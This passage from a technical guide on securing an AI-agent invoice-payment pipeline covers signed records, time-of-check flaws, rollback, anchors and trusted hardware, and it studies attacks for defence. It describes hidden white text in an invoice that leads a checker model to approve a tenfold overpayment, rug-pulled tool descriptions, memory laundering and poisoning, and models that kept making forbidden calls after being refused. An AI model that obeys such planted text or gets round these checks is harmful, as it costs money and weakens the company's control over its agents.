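| Close a run without paying | Payer | `run:*:approval` with `rejected` | Checker |
| Treat an invoice as paid | Payer | `run:*:payment` | Payer |
| Change a supplier's bank account | Accounts staff | None | No agent's |

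The runtime refuses anything that isn't in the table. In this small pipeline, the table repeats much of the registry, because each record name leads to one kind of action. The table and registry differ more for a queue called `payments` that contains both supplier payments and refunds, because an agent might be allowed to request one but not the other.

Permissions can also have limits. The company might let the checker approve up to €10,000 alone and require a person's signature above that. PCM expresses limited permissions in a signed object called a *grant*. In Ghosh's example, a person named Alice lets an agent request refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour. If a grant allows delegation, the agent can pass on the same permission or a narrower one, and the receiver checks every link back to the person.

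A genuine approval can also belong to a different request. In an early version of PCM, a receiver that relied on the protocol's overall verdict accepted a $5 approval as support for a $50 request. The protocol now lets a sender state in a message that an approval covers the request it accompanies, and the receiver then compares the approved terms with the requested ones. The invoice pipeline makes the same comparison when the payer takes the supplier and amount from the approval.

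Permissions are of little use if the runtime checks them only when an agent starts. *When Child Inherits* tested OpenClaw, a popular agent framework, by giving a subagent a program disguised as an MP3 file and telling it to make the file executable, run it, and set it to start at every login. OpenClaw stopped none of the three steps. The paper proposes fixing each agent's permissions when it is created, letting no agent grant permissions it doesn't have, and checking every call against the agent's permissions.

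### The gap between checking and paying

Take run 4830, in which the checker approves €4,200. A programmer has divided the payer's work into two tidy functions, and each fetches what it needs:

1. `is_approved(4830)` fetches the record, verifies it, finds €4,200 and returns "yes".
2. An attacker with the Redis password replaces the record with one for €42,000.
3. `pay(4830)` fetches the record again to get the amount, and sends €42,000.

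The attacker doesn't need a key, because nobody verifies the second copy. This is a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. The gap between the check and the use may be only a few milliseconds, but it grows to several seconds if the payer's model reads the checker's remark in between. An attacker can also keep switching between the two records until one switch falls in the gap.

The same flaw occurs when agents use files and web pages. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark of 66 tasks to study it. Combining rewritten prompts, monitoring for changed state, and *tool-fusing*, which joins a check and the step that depends on it, lowered the rate of such flaws in the agents' completed runs from 12% to 8%. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes later work that found the flaw in ten open-source browser agents,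 where a page can change after an agent has planned its next click. The payer can do better than 8% because it runs fixed code, and its programmer decides when that code reads the store.

The most important remedy is to read the record only once. The payment code should receive the verified supplier and amount as values, so that it has no reason to fetch the record again.

Reading once doesn't reveal that the checker withdrew its approval a second later. For that, the payer can compare versions in a *transaction*, a group of database operations that take effect together or not at all. Redis offers this through three commands, `WATCH`, `MULTI` and `EXEC`:

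```
redis.watch(approval_name, payment_name)
approval = read_record(approval_name, run, "payment-approval.v1", "pay")
if approval is nothing or approval.decision != "approved":  stop
if payment_already_started(payment_name):                   stop

redis.multi()
redis.set(payment_name, signed_record("started"))
if redis.exec() fails:  stop

bank.send(account_of(approval.supplier), approval.amount_cents,
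          reference = "run-" + run)
```

If anyone changes either record after `WATCH`, `EXEC` fails and the payer sends nothing. `WATCH` has to come before the read because it can't detect earlier changes. The bank is not part of the transaction, so a withdrawal can still come too late. The company should set the cutoff at the moment the payer writes `started`.

The attacker can also delete `started` and wait for a second payment, so the payment itself must take effect only once. Many payment services accept a unique reference and treat a second request with the same reference as a repeat of the first. With `run-4830` as the reference, deleting records in Redis can't cause a second transfer. After a crash, the payer can also safely resend any payment still marked `started`. If the bank doesn't offer this, the payer can keep a list of paid runs in a database that no other agent can write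 to.

### Results that no longer match what was checked

The gap can also fall between two agents, as in the shared-file attack from *When Child Inherits*. The main agent's task was to confirm that the shared file contained `SAFE` and then write `VERIFIED_SAFE` to a second file. A compromised subagent changed the shared file to `COMPROMISED`, but the second file still ended up containing `VERIFIED_SAFE`. Neither agent received notice of what the other had done.

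It would have helped to include a hash of the file that the main agent checked. Anyone relying on the result could then have hashed the current file and seen that it was different. The invoice hash in the checker's approval serves this purpose. A signature would not have revealed the change, because the main agent really did write `VERIFIED_SAFE`.

The paper proposes a shared log of changes instead. Before an agent commits a result, it looks in the log for changes to anything the result depends on, and repeats its check if it finds one. A model might ignore a logged change, so the stronger version makes the comparison in the framework's code for saving results. The paper describes how this would have stopped the attack but reports no measurements.

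Khan built and tested something similar for honest agents that work at the same time. S-Bus is a server that stands between the agents and their shared records and logs which version of each record every agent fetches. When an agent wants to save its work, the server does the following:

1. It locks the store so that nothing can change during the comparison.
2. It compares each version the agent fetched with the current one.
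3. If any of them has changed, it refuses the write, and the agent has to read again and redo its work.
4. Otherwise it saves the new value and raises its version number.

`WATCH` can detect the same conflicts, but the programmer has to list the records to watch. S-Bus builds the list from the agents' ordinary web requests. In the earlier case of two agents preparing work for the wrong database system, the server would have rejected both results.

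In one test, four agents planned the parts of a data pipeline in 80 runs. With the comparison switched off, 590 of 639 saved results came from agents that had read an outdated version of another agent's part. With it switched on, none of 638 did. The agents met about 15 refusals per run and recovered by reading again.

S-Bus can't detect what a model retains from earlier in a conversation. When agents used a record in another test, they had fetched it during the same step only 26.1% of the time. The server also records earlier fetches, which helps, but Khan puts the true coverage below 70%. S-Bus also assumes that agents are honest. A malicious agent could invent version numbers, and signed requests are only planned, so the invoice pipeline would still need signatures if it used S-Bus.

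### Where to put the verifier

The company can put `read_record` in a library that all three agents use, in a *proxy* (a server that all traffic to Redis passes through), or in the tool that sends the money. The best way to compare these options is by what happens when an agent bypasses the check.

| Place | What it protects | What gets through if an agent bypasses it |
|---|---|---|
| Library in each runtime | Every read that uses the library | Anything read by code that connects to Redis directly, or by a runtime under an attacker's control |
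| Proxy that checks writes | The store against bad records from its clients | Direct logins, edited files and restored backups |
| Proxy that checks reads | Every reader that connects through it | Anything read over a direct connection to Redis |
| Tool that acts | The action itself | Nothing for that action, if only this tool can carry it out |

A verification library is the easiest option to add, and it protects text that a model reads, but it depends on every programmer using it every time. A proxy enforces the check for everyone if the network blocks all other connections to Redis. Programs that read through the proxy trust it instead of the signature, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

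Payments need to be checked by the tool that makes them. The company can move the bank login out of the payer's runtime into a small payment service with its own account and its own copy of the registry. The payer sends the service the complete signed approval, and the service verifies it before making the transfer. An attacker who takes over the payer can then trigger only payments that the checker approved.

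The tool has to check what it will act on. Leong tested two checks for confining an agent to one folder. The first, simpler check looked only at the text of the path, and the second followed any links to find the true location. In 34 attempts, the path looked permissible but led outside the folder through a link. The first check allowed all 34, and the second refused them all. An approval to pay Halden Paper poses a similar problem, because it names a company but the money goes to an account. The payment service should look up the account itself instead of accepting one from the payer.

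A check at the tool protects only the tools that have it. In the same tests, Gemini-2.5-Pro tried three times to use a code-execution tool that was not on the list of tools to control. The test system did not run anything, but a real one might have.

The best arrangement for the invoice pipeline is therefore a verifier in the payment service and a library in the other runtimes. The second check takes well under a millisecond and keeps forged records away from the models.

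### Messages that carry evidence

A signed approval shows that the checker's runtime wrote it. It doesn't show that the checker ever fetched the purchase order. Models sometimes report tool calls that never happened, and a runtime will sign such a report like any other. PCM tries to close this gap by attaching evidence that the sending agent couldn't have written:

1. The agent asks a separate signing service before each tool call. The service records its decision in a log that the agent cannot edit.
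2. For important calls, another program runs the tool and reports the result to the service.
3. When the agent sends a message, it attaches the log records that support its claims, together with short proofs that these records are in the log.
4. The service signs the whole message. The receiver checks the signature and the proofs without contacting anyone.
5. The receiver classes each claim as *proven*, *unproven* or *failed*.

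If an agent reports that its tests passed, the claim is proven only if a separate program ran them and recorded success. If the agent ran them itself, the claim is unproven, because the only evidence is the agent's own report. A claim fails if its evidence is invalid or contradicts it. The unproven category lets a receiver treat a claim as something the sender said, without believing it or accusing the sender of lying.

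Agents choose the names of their tool calls, so in an early version an agent could name a harmless file read `refund-81-approved`, get a person to approve it, and then claim that the person had approved `refund-81-approved`. The receiver now needs three linked records: the approval, the request that the person answered, and the tool call that the request was about.

Ghosh suggests checking each message before it reaches a model. The receiving runtime drops messages that fail and labels each claim in the rest as either proven or only asserted by the sender. Checking authenticity therefore never depends on the model, and code still enforces the limits of any grant.

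Verification takes about a millisecond, and a message with one claim is typically 4 to 6 KB. The sender waits about a second for a log entry it can cite. The receiver has to trust the signing service completely, because anyone who controls it can fabricate evidence. PCM proves only that something happened, not that a claim based on it is still true. All ten false claims it accepted in Ghosh's own benchmark had become outdated.

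PCM is probably more than a pipeline of three agents in one company needs, but step 2 is worth borrowing. If a separate program fetched the purchase order and signed a record of it, the payment service could reject any approval without that record. The service still couldn't verify that the checker's model had compared the order and the invoice correctly.

### Covering every input

Suppose the company signs all its stored records, including the notes its models keep as memory. The payer's model also calls a tool that returns a supplier's payment terms, and the tool caches its answers unsigned. An attacker writes into the cache that Halden Paper requires payment in two instalments and that the second is now due. Every signature check still succeeds because none is applied to the forged text.

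Leong makes the same point about agent memory in general. If the runtime verifies only memory, a false instruction can still arrive as a tool result. The company therefore has to decide what to do with each input:

- The runtime verifies records from Redis, memory notes, cached tool results and saved state before using them.
- A tool result that comes straight from a service over an authenticated connection needs no signature while the runtime is using it. It needs one as soon as the runtime stores it for later.
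- The runtime accepts instructions from employees only through an authenticated login.
- Invoices, emails and web pages come from outsiders. A model may read them, but nothing in them counts as permission for an action.

If an agent sends a PCM message inside an A2A message, the signature covers only the PCM part and not any text around it, so the runtime should pass on only the part it verified.

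Blocking requests by source is simpler, but it can stop legitimate work. In one test, Leong labelled each request by its source and blocked sensitive requests from certain sources before they reached any model. This lowered the attack success rate from 18.5% to zero, but it also blocked every legitimate sensitive request from users and tools.

### When a check fails

The payer should *fail closed*, which means refusing the action when a check fails or can't be run. If the registry is missing or the key service doesn't respond, the payer waits. It must not fall back on an unsigned value or skip a step to avoid delaying payments. PCM lists any checks that a receiver skipped, and a result with skipped checks is sufficient for an audit but not for acting on the record.

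An empty reply is different from a failed check, because it usually means that the checker hasn't finished. After a failure, the payer's runtime does four things:

1. It refuses the payment and puts that run on hold in its own database. Other runs continue.
2. It copies the exact bytes it fetched to a place that no agent reads, with the record's name, the time and the reason for the refusal. Nobody should ask a model with access to tools to investigate these bytes, since they may contain a prompt injection.
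3. It alerts a person, with an urgency that depends on which check failed.
4. It asks the checker for a new approval if the cause looks harmless. The request contains the run number and a fixed error code, but nothing from the rejected record.

| Failed check | Likely causes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Size or format | A bug, or someone probing the pipeline | Hold the run and investigate the same day |
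| Key | An outdated registry, a retired key, or a forgery | Load the registry again once, then hold |
| Signature | A changed record, or software that reformatted it | Alert |
| Name, run or purpose | Someone copied a genuine record | Urgent alert |
| Permission | A misconfigured writer, or one under an attacker's control | Urgent alert, and block the writer's key |
| Freshness | A delay, or a replay | Ask once for a new approval |

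The payer must not keep retrying a record that fails verification. It polls every ten seconds, so one bad record would produce 8,640 refusals a day and hide other alerts. If each refusal also triggered a new check, an attacker could restore the bad record each time and keep the checker's model running at the company's expense. One automatic request for a new approval is enough, and after that a person should decide.

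Retrying makes sense after a version conflict between honest agents, but the number of retries should be limited. In one of Khan's tests, 16 agents competed for the same record and 85.6% of attempts met a conflict. If attempts were independent, an agent would have about a 54% chance of succeeding within five tries and would need 20 tries for a 95% chance. (Khan's paper prints 47% and 19, but its formula gives 54% and 20.) In practice, conflicts come in bursts, which lowers the odds of success, so agents should wait longer after each failure.

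The runtime also shouldn't leave the refusal to the model. Leong's test system reported refusals to the model and let it continue. Models requested deletions without permission in 105 trials, and the system refused all 123 attempts. In another test, Leong replaced a forged entry in a task list with a notice that verification had failed and left the legitimate tasks in place. Of 37 models, 34 never made the forbidden call, but GPT-4o-mini still made it every time. These replies were all to one fixed conversation, so they can't show how common the problem is, but they do show that removing a forged instruction may not prevent the action. The payment service therefore has to refuse the action even if the model still requests it.

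## Detecting old, deleted and reordered records

Run 4850 is an invoice for €9,200 from Halden Paper, and the checker has already amended its decision several times. One morning, the payer is down for a software update:

1. At 9:14, the checker signs version 7 of `run:4850:approval` with the decision `approved`. An attacker with the Redis password makes a copy.
2. At 9:20, the warehouse reports that the boxes never arrived, and the checker signs version 8 with the decision `revoked`.
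3. At 9:25, the attacker writes version 7 back.
4. At 9:30, the payer restarts and fetches version 7. The signature is valid, the name and run match, and the approval doesn't expire until 10:14. The payer sends €9,200.

This is a replay of one record. A *rollback* restores an old version of a whole store or part of it, for example from last night's Redis backup. Checking signatures detects neither attack, so the payer needs information about the latest version that the attacker can't also roll back.

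### Expiry times and one-time numbers

An expiry time limits how long an attacker can reuse an old approval. The checker's approvals last an hour, which gave the attacker plenty of time. If they lasted a minute, version 7 would have expired by 9:15. But the checker would then have to renew every unpaid approval each minute, and its clock would have to agree closely with the payer's.

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested a time limit in a system where a named person signs the decision to restart a halted agent. The verifier accepts a signed decision if its timestamp is within 300 seconds of the verifier's own clock. It accepted every decision that was 299 seconds off and rejected every one that was 301 seconds off, whether the timestamp was ahead of the clock or behind it. The limit did not prevent reuse within the window. When Fernandez submitted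 the same decision 1,000 times, the verifier accepted it every time.

The usual remedy is a *nonce*, a one-time number that the writer puts in the record and the reader saves after accepting the record. With this check on, the verifier accepted the first of the 1,000 copies and refused the other 999. A nonce would stop the payer from using one approval twice, but it wouldn't have stopped the payment in run 4850, because the payer had never used version 7 before.

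An attacker may also be able to roll back the reader's memory of used numbers. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an employee whose agent holds a single-use authorisation to delete a customer's data. After the agent has used it, the employee rewinds the agent to the moment just after the approval. The agent again holds the authorisation and doesn't remember using it, so the employee can have it delete a different customer's data. The service that deletes the data should therefore keep its own list of used authorisations. Restoring an agent after a crash can cause similar problems. In a test with Claude Code running on the model Qwen3-32B, the agent made a duplicate commit after each of 10 restores from a checkpoint, but in none of 10 runs without checkpoints.

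The reader can also choose the number. The payer sends the checker a new random number, and the checker signs its current decision together with that number. No old answer can contain the new number, so the payer knows the decision is current. But the checker then has to be running whenever the payer asks, and the company chose a shared store partly to avoid that.

### Why a counter in the same store doesn't help

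A reader that has seen version 8 can refuse version 7, but the payer was down when version 8 appeared. It has to learn the latest version number from somewhere, and the obvious place is another Redis record, `run:4850:latest`:

| Time | `run:4850:approval` | `run:4850:latest` |
|---|---|---|
| 9:14 | Version 7, `approved` | 7 |
| 9:20 | Version 8, `revoked` | 8 |
| 9:25, after the rollback | Version 7, `approved` | 7 |

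An attacker who can write to the store can replace both a payment record and the counter that holds its latest version number with older copies. If both copies say version 7, the payer finds that they match and sends the money. Signing the counter doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can reuse the checker's genuine signed statement that 7 was the latest version. Restoring a backup rolls back the record and the counter in one step.

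If the checker's runtime takes the next version number from a counter in Redis, it will sign a second, different version 8 after the counter is rolled back, and readers can't tell from the number which came later. The checker should keep its counter in its own storage.

### How a hash chain works

A *hash chain* links records so that each one depends on all earlier ones. Suppose the checker keeps a log of its decisions in Redis:

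1. The runtime writes entry 1. There is no earlier entry, so it puts 32 zero bytes where the previous hash would go. It hashes the entry number, the content and these zeros, and stores the result with the entry.
2. Entry 2 contains the hash of entry 1, and its own hash covers that value too.
3. Every later entry does the same with the entry before it.
4. A reader starts at entry 1, recomputes each hash, and checks that the next entry contains it.

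If someone changes entry 3, its hash changes and no longer matches the one in entry 4. But an attacker could simply recompute every hash from entry 3 onwards. The runtime can prevent this by using HMAC instead of a plain hash:

```
tag(i) = HMAC(K, i || entry(i) || tag(i - 1))
```

Fernandez's system keeps its signed decisions in a log of this kind. To test it, Fernandez made logs of 10 entries and tampered with them in five ways, 100 times each. The verifier detected all 500 changes:

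| Change to the log | Why verification fails |
|---|---|
| Alter a value in a middle entry | The tag doesn't match the content |
| Remove a middle entry | The next entry contains the tag of a missing entry |
| Swap the first two entries | The previous tags are in the wrong order |
| Replace a tag with random characters | The tag doesn't match the content |
| Forge the first entry's tag and copy it into the second | The forger can't compute a valid tag without the key |

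The five did not include deleting the newest entries. Suppose the log for run 4850 has eight entries, and the attacker deletes the eighth, which contains `revoked`. The remaining seven are exactly the log as it stood at 9:14, so every tag is correct. No link breaks either, because no later entry linked to entry 8. Fernandez's paper states that any deletion breaks the chain, but this holds for the newest entries only if the verifier also knows how long the log should be or what its last tag was.

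### MutMem's chained changes

*MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) records changes to an agent's memory in a chain. Each stored memory has a weight that affects how often the agent retrieves it, and the system raises or lowers the weight depending on how useful the memory proves. A component called the *housekeeper* signs each change. The signature covers the memory's identifier, its old and new weights, and a hash that ties the change to the memory's history. The database allows each change only one successor, so the history cannot branch.

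MutMem's verifier also compares the last weight in the chain with the weight in use. This detects an attacker who deletes the newest change but leaves the current weight alone. It doesn't detect one who restores the whole database to an earlier state, because the two weights then match.

In Saidi's tests, the database refused changes based on an outdated weight, attempts to branch the history, and signatures copied from another memory or company. The verifier also detected altered records, signatures and weights. None of the listed tests restored the whole database. Saidi acknowledges that a verifier needs trusted reference data from outside, and that an attacker who replaces both this data and the database can present a consistent forgery. The overhead is low, with a median of 4.9 milliseconds and just under 1 KB per change across 20 changes on one machine.

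### Merkle trees

A reader has to go through every entry to verify a chain. A *Merkle tree* lets the reader check one record without fetching the others. With eight records, the runtime hashes each one, then hashes the eight results in pairs to get four, then two, then a single *root*. To show that record 3 belongs to the tree, the store supplies three hashes: one for record 4, one for records 1 and 2 together, and one for records 5 to 8. The reader combines them with the hash of record 3 and checks that the result matches the root. For a million records, the reader needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

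MutMem uses such a tree when an agent retrieves memories. The housekeeper signs a root that covers the results and their order, so an auditor can later check what the agent received.

Changing, removing or reordering records changes the root. However, yesterday's records still match yesterday's signed root, so the reader must know which root is the latest.

### Deleted records

So far, the checker has replaced the approval with a revocation under the same name. Suppose it instead leaves the approval in place and writes the revocation as a separate record, `run:4850:revocation`. The payer now pays if it finds an approval and no revocation. If an attacker deletes the revocation, the payer finds only the approval and pays. No check fails, because the approval is valid and the revocation is no longer there to verify.

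The payer should require a recent signed statement that the approval still stands. For example, the checker could sign a timestamped list of all open approvals and their version numbers every minute. If the list is missing or more than a minute old, the payer waits. This takes one signature a minute however many invoices are open. Deleting the list can delay a payment but can't cause one. An attacker can still use the previous list until it expires.

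If someone restores an old copy of the writer registry, a stolen key that had been revoked may become active again. The registry should have a version number, and the payer should store the highest version it has seen and refuse any lower version.

### Different histories for different readers

Someone who controls the store can also mount a *forking attack*, returning different data to different readers. In run 4850, Redis could return version 7 to the payer and version 8 to the checker and the auditor, and each of them would see a valid history.

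Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004), in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, designed a file system that exposes such attacks even if the attacker runs the server. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Before reading or writing a file, a user's software downloads the signed history of all operations so far.
2. It checks the signatures and confirms that the user's own last operation is in the history.
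3. It adds the new operation and signs the whole history, including everyone else's operations.

Suppose the server hides Alice's latest change from Bob. Bob reads the file and signs a history without that change, so each history now has an operation that the other lacks. The server can't show either of them the other's later operations, because the new signatures would cover a history that doesn't match. According to lecture notes from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, the server can keep the two histories separate forever but can never rejoin them.

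This guarantee, called *fork consistency*, means that users will detect the attack as soon as one sees a later operation by the other. The full system replaces the long history with hash trees and a list of version numbers, one for each user. After a fork, Alice might have signed "Alice 3, Bob 1" and Bob "Alice 2, Bob 2". Alice's list has the higher number for Alice and Bob's has the higher number for Bob, which can't happen if both users share one history.

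Fork consistency would not have prevented the €9,200 loss. If one user makes a change and goes offline, the server can discard the change, and a later reader cannot tell. The checker and the payer would discover the fork only when they compared what they had each seen, after the payment. According to Li and colleagues, no stronger guarantee is possible without a trusted party online. They suggest adding a trusted machine that updates a single file every 5 seconds. Users who see its updates know that any fork between them began within the last 5 seconds.

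### Keeping the latest version outside the store

For payments, it is simpler to ask a trusted service directly, one that stores the latest version number and hash of each approval. This outside reference is called an *anchor*. It works only if someone who can roll back Redis cannot also roll back the anchor, so the anchor needs its own server, logins and backups.

Only the checker can add a version to the anchor, and each new version must be exactly one higher than the last. The checker updates the anchor first and then writes to Redis. If it crashes between these steps while adding version 8, the payer finds version 7 in Redis and version 8 in the anchor, and waits. If the checker wrote to Redis first, an attacker could put version 7 back before the anchor changed.

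The payer's `fresh` function could then look like this:

```
function fresh(record):
    now = current_time()
    if record.time > now + 30 seconds or record.expiry < now:
        return false

    number = random_bytes(32)
    answer = anchor.latest(record.name, number)
    if answer is missing or not signed_by_anchor(answer):
        return false

    return answer.number  == number
       and answer.name    == record.name
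       and answer.version == record.version
       and answer.hash    == sha256(record.verified_bytes)
```

The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The anchor also makes forks harder, because every reader asks the same service. If someone deletes the approval, the payer finds nothing in Redis and doesn't pay.

An anchor can also hold one digest for the whole store. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes systems that combine all stored objects into a single digest, add the value of a counter in the processor, and sign the result. A reader verifies the signature, checks that the counter value is current, and then checks the data against the digest. The hardware prevents anyone from lowering the counter. A single digest also protects the relationships between records, but every write changes it, so writers may have to wait for one another when the store is busy.

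Some designs allow a limited rollback. *Opal* (2026), a private memory for personal AI, rejects any request whose counter is no higher than the last one it accepted. But after a restart, the user's saved state may go back to the latest authenticated checkpoint. This may be acceptable if the user loses only a few recent notes, but not if it undoes a revocation.

### ElephantAgent

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANTAGENT*, apply the idea to an agent's memory and tools. They assume a powerful attacker who can:

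- read and change any unencrypted data on the agent's machine;
- delete encrypted saved state or restore an older copy, but not alter it unnoticed;
- crash the agent at any moment;
- control an outside server that provides tools.

They trust the model, the connection to it, and a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an area that the processor isolates so that even the machine's administrator cannot read or change what runs there. The agent runs in one TEE, and five copies of a ledger of approved states run in TEEs on two other machines.

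The protected state consists of the tool descriptions, the standing instructions, the conversation history and selected notes. For each user request, a component called the *Context Guard* does the following:

1. It computes a hash of the current state.
2. It sends the ledger a new random number and receives a signed answer with that number, the latest step number and the latest approved hash.
3. If anything differs, it stops before the model receives the request. Otherwise it keeps the verified state in protected memory, so the agent uses exactly what the guard checked.
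4. After the agent has finished, it works out the next state and saves an encrypted note of the pending change.
5. It adds the new hash to the ledger, which accepts only the next step number. It saves the new state locally only after it has a signed receipt.

After a crash, the guard compares its pending note with the ledger and either completes the change or discards it.

To test a rollback attack, the researchers gave an agent an instruction file naming an approved code-review service. Version 1 approved Reviewer-A, an outside company. Version 2 restricted confidential code to Reviewer-B, an internal service. They stopped the agent, restored its state from the time of version 1, and asked it to submit confidential code to the currently authorised service. The attack succeeded if the code went to Reviewer-A.

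They also tested a *rug pull*, in which a tool provider gets a harmless description approved and later adds hidden instructions to it. All systems used the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash:

| System | Leaks after rollback | Leaks after rug pull |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness, unprotected | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| MemLineage (signs each memory entry) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| A-MemGuard (compares memories for consistency) | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
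| Tool pinning (stores hashes of approved tools) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ACE (checks how information flows through a plan) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Tool Result Parsing (extracts only needed data) | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DeepSeek Harness with ElephantAgent | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

MemLineage failed because every entry in the old state had a valid signature. Tool pinning failed because the rollback restored the old hashes along with the old instructions. A-MemGuard stopped three attempts because its model happened to classify the old policy as unsafe for the task.

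Ten trials per attack are too few to estimate a rate such as 5 in 10 precisely. The zeros for ElephantAgent are more convincing than the sample size suggests, because a comparison of two hashes doesn't depend on the model's behavior or wording. Jin and colleagues also attacked the guard and ledger in 14 other ways, with 10 trials each, and all 140 attempts failed. The result for MemLineage comes from a third-party implementation, because its official code was not available.

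ElephantAgent added little delay. With differences in model speed removed, coding tasks took 1.02 to 1.07 times as long as without it. It added between 0.6 and 1.0 seconds per run, mostly for hashing and saving the state locally, and this work grows as the conversation gets longer. All 50 task runs with ElephantAgent succeeded, as did all 50 without it.

ElephantAgent does not prevent prompt injection through normal use. In 10 trials, an outside notice with a malicious instruction entered the agent's history as an ordinary tool result, and the ledger accepted the new state each time. In all 10 trials, another model, GPT-6 Astra, then read the history and correctly identified the step where the notice had entered. It raised no false alarms in 10 clean sessions. The system could then restore the last clean state, but recovery can't take back confidential data or money that the agent has already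 sent.

ElephantAgent's check passed every time the researchers changed an ordinary file in the agent's workspace, and the false content later reached the model as a tool result. A record that the payer fetches from Redis would probably arrive the same way. So ElephantAgent would protect the payer's own memory, but the company would still need a separate anchor for the approvals in the shared store.

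It also depends on the hardware and on enough ledger copies staying online. In the experiment, three of the five copies ran on one machine, so losing that machine would have stopped the agent. The designers chose to have the agent stop in such cases because they consider stopping safer than acting on old data.

### Restoring a backup on purpose

Administrators sometimes have good reason to roll back a store. According to *Always-On Agents*, only 27 of the 435 works on agent memory it covers offer a rollback mechanism, and a careless recovery can resend a payment or bring back a revoked permission.

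Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring all of it. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) demonstrates this with the agent framework Hermes, which saves copies of an agent's files but keeps some security verdicts elsewhere:

1. Hermes saves a copy of a malicious code repository before the agent changes any files.
2. The agent checks the changed version and records a favourable verdict.
3. The user rolls the files back. The malicious version returns, but the favourable verdict remains.

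Nobody forged the files or the verdict. A hash of what the agent had checked would have revealed the mismatch, as it would have with the `VERIFIED_SAFE` file.

After restoring Redis, the company should keep the payer switched off until it has compared every open approval with the anchor. The checker reviews any that don't match and signs new versions with higher numbers. Nobody should lower the numbers in the anchor to make the old records pass. If the company has lost the anchor too, the checker has to review all unpaid invoices again.

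### Choosing by harm and cost

The invoice pipeline can have an anchor without special hardware. The payment service can keep the latest version and hash of each approval in its own database, where only the checker's login may add versions. This protects against anyone who has only the Redis password. Trusted hardware is worthwhile if the company also wants protection from the people who run its servers, or if someone else owns the servers.

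| What an old or missing record could do | Reasonable protection | Main cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste some work, such as an old cached result | A short expiry time | Regular renewal | Replay before expiry |
| Repeat an action | One-time numbers, remembered by the service that acts | A lasting list of used numbers | Old permissions that nobody has used |
| Mislead an investigation | A signed hash chain, with its latest hash copied elsewhere every hour | Storage and regular checks | Loss of entries since the last copy |
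| Send money or revive a withdrawn permission | An anchor on a separate server | Another service that must stay online | Someone who controls the anchor |
| The same, with untrusted server administrators | An anchor on trusted hardware | Special machines and a more complex recovery | Flaws in the hardware or its software |

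## When an authorised writer signs a false value

Run 4867 is an invoice from Halden Paper for €18,400, ten times the amount on the purchase order. The PDF contains a line of white text on a white background. It explains that Halden Paper now bills by the pack instead of the box, so a tenfold difference from the order is correct. The pipeline has all the protections described so far:

1. The invoice reader's model extracts the supplier and the amount, and copies the hidden line into a field for remarks. Its runtime signs the record.
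2. The checker's runtime verifies the record. The signature, name and run are correct, so it passes the record to its model together with the purchase order.
3. The model accepts the explanation and replies `approved`.
4. The checker's runtime adds the supplier, the amount and the hash of the invoice record. It registers the new version with the anchor and stores the signed approval.
5. The payment service checks the signature, the permission and the version, finds nothing wrong, and sends €18,400.

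The signature correctly shows that the checker's runtime wrote `approved`. The approval is current, and nobody stole a key or tampered with Redis. But none of the checks tested whether the invoice should have been approved.

### Four causes of a false approval

An investigator who looks into this payment finds a validly signed approval for an invoice that the checker should have rejected. Someone might have stolen the checker's key or taken control of its runtime, or the model might have been deceived or simply wrong. Each cause needs a different repair:

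| Cause | What the attacker can choose | What an investigator might find | First repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | Every field of the record | An approval that is missing from the checker's own log | Revoke the key |
| Runtime under an attacker's control | Every field, while the access lasts | Unfamiliar programs, or unusual signing requests | Block the checker's login, rebuild the machine, then replace the key |
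| Deceived model | The decision | A persuasive sentence in the model's input | Limit what the decision can cause |
| Honest mistake | Nothing | Input that doesn't support the answer | Add an independent check |

Replacing the key is essential after a theft, as the SharePoint attacks showed, but it doesn't help when a model has been deceived, because the next bad approval would still have a valid signature, made with the new key.

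The second column depends on how the company wrote its runtime. A thief with the checker's key can approve any amount for any run. The supplier in run 4867 could influence only one word of the approval, because the runtime takes the rest from the invoice record, but that was enough because the supplier had also written the invoice.

To tell a deception from a mistake, the investigator needs the exact text that the model received, so the company should keep it. Even with that text, the investigator may still be unable to tell, because a supplier's clumsy wording can mislead a model unintentionally. The company can defend itself without knowing the supplier's motives, because the same defences work against deception and mistakes.

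### How a summary hides its source

In run 4867, a person who opens the invoice record can still find the hidden line. It is much harder to trace a claim after a model has put it into its own words. Suppose the checker keeps notes about suppliers:

1. In March, Halden Paper sends a twelve-page document with its terms of business. Page nine mentions that invoices may be ten times the order because of pack sizes.
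2. The checker's model summarises the document, and one line of the summary is "Halden Paper: tenfold differences from the order are normal." The runtime signs this note and stores it.
3. In October, an invoice for €18,400 arrives with no hidden text. The runtime fetches the note, verifies the signature and adds the note to the model's input.
4. The model approves the invoice.

The signature is genuine because the checker wrote the note. But the note no longer shows that the claim came from the company that profits from it, a problem security researchers call *laundering*.

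*MemLineage* tests a similar case. In one session, an agent reads a vendor's document and saves a summary under the user's name. In a later session, the agent retrieves only the summary and then tries to send an email. A system that checked only signatures classed the summary as trusted and as having no earlier sources, and allowed the email.

That test used a scripted agent. When real models ran the same workflow without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex tried to send the email in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. GPT-5.2 never tried. Laundering therefore doesn't always work, but the attacker loses little by trying, because the note stays in memory and may influence many later decisions.

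### Poisoning shared memory through ordinary use

Some attackers can get a false record stored without sending a document. In MINJA, an attack that Dong and colleagues published in 2025, the attacker only asks the agent ordinary questions and never writes to its memory directly. The agent saves records of these exchanges and later retrieves them when it answers other questions.

Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, studied a similar attack by a member of a team. Three agents discuss each question over two rounds. If their answer is correct, the system saves the whole discussion, and it later shows the agents the three saved discussions most similar to the new question. One of the agents is malicious and wants the team to give a particular wrong answer to a future question:

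1. It picks up to three earlier questions that resemble the target.
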